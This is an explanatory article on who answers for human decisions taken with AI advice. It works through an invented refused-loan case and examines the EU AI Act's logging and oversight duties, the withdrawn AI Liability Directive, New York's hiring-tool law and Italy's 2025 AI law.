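# Accountability for human decisions made with AI support

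## What it means to answer for a decision made with AI advice

Accountability for a decision made with help from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must explain it, justify it and face consequences for it. A decision is AI-assisted when a person takes or signs it after receiving a score, recommendation, summary or draft from an AI system. Lenders, police officers, judges, doctors and welfare caseworkers all take such decisions. In UK finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms already used AI. Rules on AI mostly require organisations to monitor these systems through logs, checks and audits, and to have people who can overrule them. They seldom settle who is accountable when a person follows the system and someone is harmed as a result.

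### A refused loan

In an invented case, an applicant asks a bank for £10,000. The bank's scoring system, bought from a vendor, estimates a 20% chance of default. The bank's cut-off is 12%, so the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse, and the officer refuses. The estimate rests largely on an unpaid debt in the applicant's credit file, but the debt belongs to a previous tenant at the same address. The applicant had explained this in a letter attached to the application. Two months later, the credit bureau corrects the file. With the correct information, the estimate would have been 6%, and the bank would have lent under its own policy. By then, the applicant has borrowed elsewhere at a much higher rate.

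The officer is the human decision-maker, the person who takes or signs the decision. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The vendor is a provider, an organisation that develops such a system or sells it under its own name. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also uses the terms "deployer" and "provider". If the vendor built its product on a separate developer's model, six parties might have to answer for the decision.

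| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The score, the recommendation, and as much of the file as they read | This refusal, or at least its timing, by asking for a check |
| Manager | How many files each officer handles, and how often officers depart from the recommendation | The minutes per file and the reasons officers must write down |
| Bank (deployer) | Its lending policy, past complaints, and what the vendor disclosed | The cut-off, the choice of system, the procedure for disputed debts |
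| Vendor (provider) | How the product turns a credit file into a recommendation | The screen, for instance by flagging scores that hang on one entry |
| Model developer | The training data and the general error rates, but nothing about this applicant | How strongly one entry moves the estimate |
| Data supplier (credit bureau) | That shared addresses sometimes attach a debt to the wrong person | The false entry |

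Nobody in the table knew both that the entry was false and that it had decided the score. The officer had access to the letter but may not have known how much the debt affected the score, while the vendor knew the weights but had never heard of the applicant. Real deployers may know less than this bank does. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, which covers the same survey of 118 firms, reported that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employees who decide with algorithmic support mostly keep the final responsibility, have no say in whether or how their employer uses the system, and must often work faster once it arrives.

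The table deliberately omits the software. People do blame it, but *No One to Blame* (2026) treats this as one way accountability shifts away from those who should bear it, because users credit a human-like system with agency even though it cannot understand or feel any consequence.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" combines three different questions. Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and most philosophers think it requires some knowledge of what one was doing and some control over it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

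Accountability, blame and liability can fall on different people. Suppose the officer never opened the letter because the manager allowed six minutes per file. The officer still has to account for the refusal when the manager asks, but much of the blame probably belongs to whoever set the six-minute limit. If the applicant wins compensation, the bank may well have to pay it, even if none of its directors did anything blameworthy. Usage of "accountability" in the literature is looser. Adensamer and colleagues cite a review that defines it as a kind of liability, and they use the word for liability, blame and burden together.

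AI advice complicates moral responsibility because responsibility depends on knowledge. For Adensamer and colleagues, a person can bear responsibility for a decision made with an algorithm only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question its output. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn behave in ways no human can predict, so sometimes no human can rightly bear responsibility for what they do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the debate over this "responsibility gap" from Matthias's argument onward. Later writers split the gap into four, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes in a discussion of people who work with swarms of machines in emergencies. In the first, there is nobody whom others can legitimately blame. In the second, the people involved cannot explain the decision. In the third, citizens get no explanation from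 public institutions. In the fourth, nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

Matthias's argument fits the refused loan poorly. The system was given a false debt and produced a high estimate, as anyone who knew the product would have expected. The case is an example of the last of the four gaps, because each party had part of what was needed to prevent the error but none had enough reason to act on it. This problem is older and easier to solve than that of machines whose behavior no one can predict, and better procedures could fix much of it.

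### Bovens's definition, applied to the officer

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability starts from a definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition isn't limited to them, and several works, including *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), apply it to algorithms.

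In the loan case the obvious actor is the officer, but the forum is harder to identify. Bovens lists at least five kinds of accountability: political (to elected representatives, voters and the press), legal (to courts), administrative (to auditors and regulators), professional (to peers) and social (to clients and interest groups). An individual loan officer rarely faces any of these and answers instead to a line manager, while the bank answers to the regulator and the courts. The applicant can ask questions and form a judgement, but can impose few consequences beyond a complaint and may have no right to hear from the officer. So the officer's duty to explain is chiefly to a manager who shares the bank's interest in the answer.

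AI advice complicates explaining and justifying more than any other element of accountability. An officer who says "The system put the risk at 20%" has described the system but not their own conduct, which includes whether they read the letter, whether they considered asking the credit bureau, and why they refused anyway. The system's recommendation may well explain the refusal, but it justifies the refusal only if relying on it was reasonable for this particular file, and a forum can judge that only by asking about the file. Similarly, *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that where a person was meaningfully involved, organisations must make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the help of an AI output.

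To judge the refusal, the forum needs a standard, here presumably the bank's lending policy and its rules on disputed debts. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The officer could face anything from an awkward conversation to dismissal, and the forum might also reverse the refusal, which is probably what the applicant cares about. Transparency alone is therefore not enough. Even if the bank published full documentation of its scoring system, nobody would have accounted for this refusal unless somebody could question the officer or the bank about it and act on the answer. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) concludes that information from the actor should help the forum to deliberate and impose consequences.

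Bovens also gives four ways for a forum to handle the "problem of many hands", which arises when many people contributed to an outcome. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body. It can hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below. It can pick any member and hold that member answerable for the whole, though Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but demands the most evidence. All four apply within one organisation. In the loan case, three of the six parties are outside companies that the applicant may never have dealt with. The Bank of England survey suggests this is common, since a third of AI uses in the sector came from third parties.

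### When a person decides, and when a person only signs

No person makes or signs a fully automated decision. The applicant fills in a web form, the software compares the estimate with the cut-off, and a refusal goes out. Such decisions were rare in UK finance in 2024. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 2% of AI uses in the survey involved fully autonomous decision-making, while 55% involved some degree of automation. The label "AI-assisted" can mislead for the many uses that are only partly automated.

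It can mislead because the person approves nearly everything. Spanish police use a program named VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. Officers may overrule the score, but according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, they accepted it about 95% of the time. The investigation also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an outside audit by a Spanish foundation, concluded from the same 95% that the authorities were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. (The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, so these figures describe the earlier version.)

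A 95% agreement rate does not show whether loan officers are deciding for themselves. Officers who judged every case would also agree with a good system most of the time, so the rate alone cannot distinguish them from officers who accept recommendations without judging the case, whether from haste or from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans and found that managers' final risk ratings differed substantially from those of the bank's scorecard, but that this discretion had shrunk over time. The study could not determine whether the scorecard had improved or the managers had come to rely on it more. To know whether a loan officer really decided, one would want to know what the officer would have done without a recommendation.

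Advice can also steer a person without the person noticing. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a hypothetical algorithm that learns from past decisions that a loan manager is too lenient toward applicants of the manager's own racial group, and recommends lower credit scores for that group to offset the bias. The manager weighs every file and signs every decision, but the algorithm's designer has also shaped the result.

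The label misleads in the other direction when the AI contributes one fact to a long document. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised a Birmingham safety panel to bar visiting Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match, and on 16 October the panel agreed. The force supplied a written report when the panel reconsidered the decision on 24 October. In a letter titled *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary listed eight inaccuracies in that report (Cooke, 2026). One was a reference to an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. An interviewee traced this error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Most of the other inaccuracies overstated or garbled what had happened at a match in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributed a larger role to AI,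 citing confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also begun with a Copilot query.

The written report fits the definition of AI-assisted work, although it would still contain seven errors without the phantom match. The ban itself is harder to classify as an AI-assisted decision because the panel first agreed to it eight days before receiving the report, though Cooke thought the inaccuracies were already in the police commanders' minds. Several people may still have to answer for what happened. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police misconduct watchdog, said it was investigating the former chief constable, three other officers, and a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has announced no findings against any of them. By then the chief constable had retired after the home secretary declared a loss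 of confidence, although the home secretary had no power of dismissal, as *Dr John Fox, Senior Lecturer in Police Studies, writes for The Conversation* recounts.

### Is the system working, and who answers for this decision?

Monitoring rules tend to merge two questions that the refused loan shows are separate. One is whether the system is working as intended. Suppose the bank earns £800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on a default. If the probability of default is *p*, lending is profitable when 800(1 − *p*) > 6,000*p*, or when *p* is below about 11.8%, which is why the cut-off is 12%. Suppose also that the system correctly estimates a 20% probability of default for each of 100 applicants. Eighty of them would repay, but lending to all 100 would cost the bank £56,000, so it refuses them all by design. Refusing someone who would have repaid is therefore not evidence of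 a fault.

The bank's monitoring team compares the system's estimates with actual defaults among the people who got loans, finds that they match, sees no outages, and correctly reports that the system is working as intended. The team could hardly have caught the applicant's case, because a bank never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid, and because the system handled the false debt as it would have handled a real one. The report does not settle whether the officer should have read the letter, whether six minutes was enough, or who owes the applicant an explanation or money. A report that found faults in the system would not have settled these questions either, since a careful officer might still have been expected to catch the error.

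The ICO guidance distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation governed its system well, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify what happened in one particular decision. It classes the "responsibility explanation", which covers who is accountable, as strictly speaking "entirely process-based". The affected person learns which roles manage the system and whom to contact for a review, but the organisation need not identify a specific person. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for investigating harm done by autonomous AI agents, instead audits "the event rather than the system".

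British financial regulation has settled part of the second question. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, that their regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. It is less clear what that requires of any one manager. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reported that MPs asked the FCA in January to explain by the end of the year what accountability and assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The regulator published examples of good and poor practice in October, but the lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they did little to clarify its expectations. None of this addresses the accountability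 of the loan officer or the vendor.

There are four competing views on who should answer for a loan decision made with AI advice. Some people would focus on supervising the system, because they think sound monitoring and human oversight prevent the bad advice that leads to bad decisions. Others think the loan officer must answer, because whoever can refuse a loan should have to defend the refusal. A third group holds the bank responsible because it chose the system, set the cut-off and decided how long officers could spend on each file. A fourth would have the vendor and the developer share the liability, because only they can find and repair the faults they built in.

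## The case for supervising the system

### Prevention, patterns and existing law

People who would put supervision first argue that compensation comes after the harm, if at all. No award could help the women whose partners killed them after the Spanish program VioGén had scored their risk as low. And when the harm is smaller, hardly anyone sues. Suppose the bank in the refused-loan case handles 50,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 200 of them over debts that belong to previous tenants. Each of those applicants borrows elsewhere and pays £900 more in interest. Together they lose £180,000 a year, but no single claim would cover a lawyer's fee. If the vendor changed the screen to flag scores that depend on one disputed entry, officers could catch many of the 200 before refusing them. An authority that could order that change would help these applicants more than a right to sue that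 none of them uses.

A supervisor can also detect patterns across decisions that no applicant can see. Suppose the bank lends to 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and to 45% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. The difference appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and applicants and loan officers see only their own cases. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documents they need through the authorities that supervise AI. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) also lists early detection of risks as one of the official aims of incident reporting.

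Supporters can add that a monitoring law doesn't need to cover liability, because liability law already exists. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which never became law, noted that every national liability system in the EU already includes duties of care based on how a reasonable person should act. Such a duty could, for instance, require a business to choose a system with particular features for a particular task. The proposal described safety rules and liability rules as "two sides of the same coin" that apply at different moments. On this view, the AI Act can leave out the loan officer because the applicant may already sue a careless bank under national law.

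### What the AI Act puts on record

The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, policing and credit. If the invented bank were in the EU, its scoring system would be in the second group. Six articles contain most of the Act's monitoring and oversight requirements.

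| Article | What goes on record | Who can see it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (logs) | Events in the system that bear on risk and monitoring | Whoever holds the log, and authorities on request | A fine for the provider |
| 14 (human oversight) | The oversight features, in the technical documentation, but no individual decisions | Authorities | A fine for the provider |
| 19 (provider's logs) | The provider's share of the logs, for at least six months | The provider, and authorities on request | A fine for the provider |
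| 26 (deployer's duties) | The deployer's share of the logs, for at least six months | The deployer, and authorities on request | A fine for the deployer |
| 72 (monitoring after sale) | Data on how the system performs over its lifetime | The provider, and authorities that ask for its documentation | Penalties under national law |
| 73 (serious incidents) | A report, an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action | The national authority, which notifies the Commission | Penalties under national law |

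*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. These purposes all concern the system's behaviour. In the loan case, a log that met them might contain the credit data, the 20% estimate, the recommendation and the time. It would not show whether the officer opened the applicant's letter unless the vendor had chosen to record that.

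For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 12(3) sets a higher minimum. The log must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. This minimum applies only to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, so the duty to identify verifiers doesn't extend to credit, hiring or welfare systems.

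The duty accompanies a rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* that a deployer may not act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the rule is considered disproportionate. When the rule is lifted, it is unclear whether the log needs any names. Even a log with both names might not show what the two people looked at or why they agreed.

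Article 14's requirements for all high-risk systems are mainly about design. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to do any of these things in a given case, or to record whether they considered doing so. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) similarly objected that the draft put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities.

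The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for support is probably the most useful to the applicant. A regulator could argue that an officer with six minutes per file lacks the support to oversee anything, and could penalise the bank for it, but this would not be a finding against the officer.

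Article 26 also obliges deployers to monitor the system and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Banks get an easier route, since they satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Deployers whose Annex III systems help to make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The applicant would therefore learn that the bank used a high-risk system, though not from this article what the system recommended or what the officer made of it. (Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions.)

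The rules on police use of facial recognition on recorded footage go further. Police must document each use in the relevant case file and make that record available on request to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and to the data protection authority. Legislators were therefore able to tie a record to an individual case, but they did not require this of lenders or employers.

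How long logs are kept depends partly on who holds them. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A rejected job applicant who discovers an error after eight months might therefore find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. A bank must keep its logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may well mean keeping them longer.

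Article 72 covers performance rather than single events. It requires providers to run a system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on how their product performs throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act (SpringLex, *Article 72*). This part of the Act is the best suited to finding patterns, because a provider can compare many customers. But providers have the same blind spot about refused borrowers as the bank's own monitoring team.

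### When something goes wrong

Of the six articles, Article 73 comes closest to requiring an account of a single event. It covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms, a definition the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance. These harms include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that providers must report these incidents. The word "indirectly" matters for AI-assisted decisions because it can plausibly cover harm that results when a person follows a system's bad advice.

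The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

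This is a serious duty, but the vendor investigates its own product and may know nothing about what the deployer's staff did. Article 73 has no provision for informing the person harmed. The refused loan might not be reportable, because the system did not malfunction in the ordinary sense and the applicant's loss is small. The strongest argument for reporting it would be that using false data breached a data protection duty and therefore a fundamental right, but a vendor could easily disagree.

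*Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets fines of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. These fines apply to breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the provider's duties in Article 16, which include complying with Articles 12, 14 and 19. They do not cover Articles 72 and 73, so penalties for breaching those depend mostly on national rules.

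The 2026 amendments closed this gap for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine providers of these systems for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. The fines go to the EU budget rather than to the people harmed by the breach.

The same amendments also provide for something close to the questioning that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. During an inspection, AI Office officials may ask an organisation's staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. A loan officer is unlikely to be questioned this way, because the AI Office's powers exclude the credit systems of financial institutions and cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Even then, the officials would be asking about compliance with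 the Act, not about a particular loan refusal.

For decisions about loans, jobs or welfare payments, these articles require records of what the system did and a competent person who can overrule it. They don't require a record of what that person read or considered, or of their reasons, and they don't oblige that person to answer to the applicant. A bank could therefore comply with all of them and still be unable to explain why its officer followed the system's recommendation.

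### Systems that supposedly do not influence the decision

Some systems avoid even these duties. Article 6(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
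- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their finances or behaviour, is always high-risk, so the bank's scoring system could not use the exemption. A tool that summarises the applicant's letters for the officer might qualify, since its vendor could call summarising a preparatory task. If the summary leaves out the sentence about the previous tenant, the officer may see nothing unusual and refuse the loan. The tool would then have materially influenced the decision, even though its vendor had honestly concluded before selling it that it would not.

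Before anyone has used a product, the provider itself decides whether it will influence decisions, based on the product's intended purpose. But the actual influence depends on how much time officers have, whether they still open the original documents, and how much they trust the tool. If the provider concludes that the exemption applies, the duties on logs, oversight and incident reports do not apply, and an investigator would have fewer records to test that conclusion.

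As a check, the Act requires the provider to document its assessment, hand it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration duty in 2026, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, as the law firm Cooley explains. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and exempt systems, and it published a draft in 2026. Even a final version wouldn't bind the courts, so the provider would still make the initial assessment and judges would have the final say.

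### What the Commission conceded, and what it withdrew

The Commission itself described the limits of this approach while the AI Act was still a proposal. Recital 2 of its 2022 liability proposal says that authorisations, checks, monitoring and administrative sanctions help prevent damage but "do not provide individual relief" to people whom AI has harmed. According to recital 16, the Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems but gives the injured person no right of access to them. The final Act includes the right to an explanation in Article 86 but still gives the injured person no general right to the logs.

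The European Commission also doubted that existing liability law could fill the gap on its own. A claimant normally has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The Commission warned in Recital 3 that the opacity and complexity of some AI systems could make this excessively difficult or even impossible. This weakens the argument that a monitoring law can safely leave compensation to national courts, at least when the parties dispute how the system works.

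The proposal offered two remedies. First, a court could have ordered a provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant showed a plausible case. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Second, if the claimant proved fault and showed that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that causal link. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and the defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

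These remedies would have done little for the refused applicant, since recital 15 excluded cases in which a person had merely taken the system's advice into account. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, published that February, that it would withdraw the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

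In the consultation before the proposal, consumer organisations, academic institutions and individual citizens strongly supported both an easier burden of proof and liability without fault. Most businesses that responded called liability without fault disproportionate, and businesses also warned against shifting the burden of proof entirely. The Commission chose the mildest of the tools it had considered, but the proposal still failed. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, but it covers defective products, not careless decisions.

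### When the duties begin

The monitoring half of the plan is also behind schedule. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union explained the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

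The postponement covers Articles 6, 12, 14, 19 and 26, except for the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on Article 6. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and formally began to apply in August 2026. They probably have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans.

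Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so the provider may keep selling copies of the same design. A bank that bought its scoring system in 2026 and never substantially changed it could remain outside these rules indefinitely. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whatever their age.

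### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some evidence of how supervision works in practice. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

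The audit compares selection rates. If 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool advances 100 men (25%) and 60 women (20%), the women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 25, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The law applies only if the tool's output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters also read every CV can say the score is only one consideration among several, even if the recruiters follow it 95% of the time. This is because the definition concerns the weight the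 employer gives the score, which few employers measure.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The study did not conclude that the others were breaking the law. They may have used no such tool, decided that theirs fell below the threshold, or ignored the law. An outsider can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

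The New York State Comptroller later audited the department's enforcement of the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

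### How defenders can reply

Defenders can fairly object that Local Law 144 is a weak version of their idea. It places the duties on each employer, although a few vendors supply many of them. The AI Act places most of the duties on the vendor, so one inspection could lead to a fix for every customer. Its maximum fines are also thousands of times higher. A New York employer that considers itself out of scope can stay silent, whereas a vendor that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons and register the system. These differences should make it harder to avoid the rules unnoticed, though nobody can test that until the duties begin in December 2027.

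The Comptroller's audit also gives defenders some support. The auditors reviewed the same companies as the department and found many more potential violations, which suggests that the department failed through lack of effort and skill. A better enforcer might have made the law work. However, Europe has not yet shown that it can supply one, since slow progress in setting up national authorities was one reason for postponing the Act's duties.

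Another reply is that the other views on who should answer depend on supervision. A rejected candidate can't sue over a tool they have never heard of, and a court can't judge a loan officer's conduct without knowing what was on the screen. In its liability proposal, the Commission similarly expected that the Act's logs and documentation would sometimes give claimants enough evidence that they wouldn't need a presumption. This is probably the best argument for logging duties, but it holds only if someone other than the company and its regulator can obtain the logs.

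Defenders have less to say about the threshold for deciding which tools are covered. New York's law covers tools that substantially assist a decision, and the EU's covers those that materially influence one. Both let a company make the first judgment about whether its tool meets the test, and the company saves money if it decides the tool doesn't. Legislators could remove this problem by covering every tool whose output reaches the person deciding, regardless of its supposed influence. That would include many harmless summarizing and sorting tools, and the cost of covering them is presumably why neither law does so.

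## The case that the person who decides must answer

People who would hold the human decision-maker accountable think monitoring rules leave out the most obvious fact in the refused-loan case, which is that the officer had a choice. The officer refused the loan after the screen recommended refusal, but could have opened the applicant's letter, telephoned the credit bureau or put the file aside for a day.

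### Advice, choice and someone to face

Professionals have always based decisions on work they couldn't have done themselves. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a blood test answers for the prescription, even though a laboratory ran the test. A judge who believes an expert witness is still responsible for the judgment. On this view, a score from an AI system is one more piece of advice, and much of a professional's skill lies in knowing how far to trust advice.

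*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) summarises the philosopher Alex London's argument that medicine was opaque long before AI. Clinicians often can't say how they formed their overall impression of a patient, and they routinely prescribe drugs that are poorly understood, yet they still answer for those decisions. This is a reply to the objection that doctors understand blood tests, whereas nobody at the bank understands the scoring system.

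When a named person decides, the victim also has someone to confront. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant, April, because she is a black woman. April can blame Herbert, demand an apology and call for sanctions. If a fully automated system instead ranked her last for the same reason, and nobody could have foreseen it, she would be in the same moral position as Berta, a victim of a natural disaster who has nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues find this hard to accept, because many people built and used the system that harmed April. They also expect a manager who can be blamed to take more care.

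Their other reason is practical. When a fully automated system does harm, the companies involved can blame one another, and some of them may have done nothing wrong, since even a well-tested system can fail when a case combines unusual features. If a person made the decision, as the loan officer did, there is at least one obvious candidate for blame.

This view does not require the officer to answer alone. Baum and colleagues allow that companies may share the blame if they could and should have done more. Some laws that follow this view are less careful to allow for shared blame.

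### Recital 15

The European Commission used similar reasoning in recital 15 of its proposed AI Liability Directive to explain why most AI-assisted decisions would fall outside it:

1. The directive should cover harm that an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, causes through some person's fault.
2. It need not cover harm that follows from a human assessment and a human act, if the system only gave information or advice that the person took into account.
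3. In such a case the claimant can trace the harm back to the human act, because the system's output does not come between that act and the harm.
4. Proving causation is therefore no harder than it would be without AI, and the claimant needs no special help.

The third step depends on the order of events. The Commission worried mainly about cases in which a person's mistake affects the system and the system then does the damage. If a company feeds a system bad data, for example, an outsider may be unable to prove that the data produced the harmful output. When a system advises a loan officer, the output comes first, then the officer's refusal, then the applicant's loss. The applicant has the bank's refusal letter and can easily show that the refusal led to more expensive borrowing, so the recital is right about the one link between refusal and loss.

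The case for holding the person who decides answerable rests on the premise that the human assessment is a fresh start, so a court need not examine the AI advice that preceded it. This is doubtful because the advice makes fault harder to prove, even when it leaves causation simple. To win a fault-based claim, the applicant must also prove that the officer was careless, and an officer who follows a well-tested system may have acted reasonably. To show otherwise, the applicant would need to know what was on the screen, how reliable such scores are when they depend on a single debt, and whether the officer opened the letter.

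The applicant might also prefer to sue the vendor for designing a screen that did not flag such scores. In that claim, the system's output does come between the vendor's mistake and the loss, which is the difficulty the Commission wanted to relieve, but the officer comes between them too. The recital would have excluded this claim as well, because the exclusion depended on how the harm came about, not on whom the claimant was suing.

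In *AI Liability in Europe*, the legal scholar Botero Arcila calls the recital's assumption about people and machines too simplistic and warns that it could reward bad design. If a vendor escapes the directive whenever a person takes the final step, the vendor has a reason to add a person with only apparent control, even where a more automated system would be safer. Botero Arcila proposed extending the directive to every combination of human and AI, whatever the person's role.

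A 2024 study for the European Parliament suggested a narrower change. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, the study recommended that the directive explicitly link the system's output to the damage whenever someone breached the AI Act's rules on human oversight. This would have given weight to whether the person had the training and authority to disagree with the system. The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025, so neither change could be made through it.

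### Italy's law and a rule for doctors

Italy enacted a stronger version of the view in September 2025. Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) lets public administrations use AI only to support their decisions. Article 14 adds that the person remains "l'unica responsabile" (solely responsible) for any measure or procedure in which they used it. Article 15 reserves for judges every decision on how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. Article 13 limits AI in the professions to supporting tasks, requires that human intellectual work predominate, and requires professionals to tell clients in plain language which systems they use.

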